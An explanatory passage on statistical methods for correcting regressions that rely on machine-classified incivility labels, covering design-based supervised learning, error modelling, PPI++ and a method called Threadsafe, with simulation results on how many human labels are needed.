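Many studies require a regression rather than a simple difference between two shares, for example to test whether women receive more incivility than men of the same party and seniority. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, a method for correcting such regressions for classifier errors. In one of the paper's simulations, the machine labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time.

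Their method replaces each reply's label with a corrected one. It starts with a predicted label *g*, from a model that takes the machine label and other information about the reply. If coders read the reply, the method adds the difference between their label *y* and the prediction, divided by the probability *π* that the researchers would select that reply:

$$\tilde y = g+\frac{y-g}{\pi}$$

A reply that nobody reads keeps the model's prediction, *g*, as its label. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for a reply that had a one-in-100 chance of selection, and the coder marks it uncivil, which counts as 1. Its corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7/0.01, or 70.3. That number makes no sense as a description of one reply, but the reply also represents 99 others that the coders didn't read, and the average over the whole collection is right. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels.

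The method requires every reply to have some chance of being selected for labelling, and researchers must know that chance. They can therefore oversample replies to women, or replies with high toxicity scores, as long as they record the probabilities. The method does not work if coders labelled only the replies that scored above 0.7, because the rest had no chance of selection. Researchers also cannot use labels from one election to correct a study of the next, because the later replies could not have been selected.

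TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead model the errors themselves. Their method estimates how the classifier's label depends on the true label and on other variables, such as the legislator's gender. For a reply that nobody has labelled by hand, it considers both possibilities, uncivil and civil, and weights each by how likely it is given the classifier's label. The method works whether incivility is the outcome of a regression or an explanatory variable, as it would be in a study of whether abuse makes legislators leave office.

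The correction also relies on a stronger assumption, that the error model is right. If the classifier misses more abuse of women and the researcher leaves gender out of the error model, the correction won't remove the bias. In simulations with classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate, the method recovered the true effects using between 100 and 400 hand labels. In one of these simulations, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues deliberately simulated large effects, so the small differences typical of research on political replies would take more hand labels to detect.

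Even methods with weak assumptions can be unreliable when there are few hand labels. In simulated studies with 250 labels, Yue and Vance found that the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value 89% of the time on average and 55% in the worst case. For design-based supervised learning, the figures were 93% and 79%. Both methods used simple random samples, and the worst results came from measures that depended heavily on a few comments in short threads. With 1,000 or more labels, both methods' intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time on average.

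Their own method, Threadsafe, has coders label the comments that most affect the result and are hardest for a model to predict. Its intervals were about three-quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. With Threadsafe, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's errors had created, but 250 were not. Even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the raters' labels from no trend.

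All these methods correct the classifier towards the human labels, so they keep any bias in the labels. If coders excuse harsh replies to men more readily than the same replies to women, the corrected comparison will understate the incivility men receive relative to women. The corrected figure also depends on how many people rate each comment. On the news comments, the ratio measuring the spread of toxicity from a comment to its replies was 2.4 when the labels came from all of a comment's raters, but 1.6 when they came from one. A study with one rater per reply would converge on the lower figure, however many replies it labelled.

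Researchers can apply these corrections to existing Perspective studies even after the service closes, because the corrections require only the old scores and some new human labels. A team that kept its replies and their scores could have people label a random thousand replies and publish a corrected estimate. The scores that Hartmann and colleagues archived are harder to correct, because the archive holds record identifiers instead of texts, and some of the original posts, probably including the most hostile, may no longer be available.
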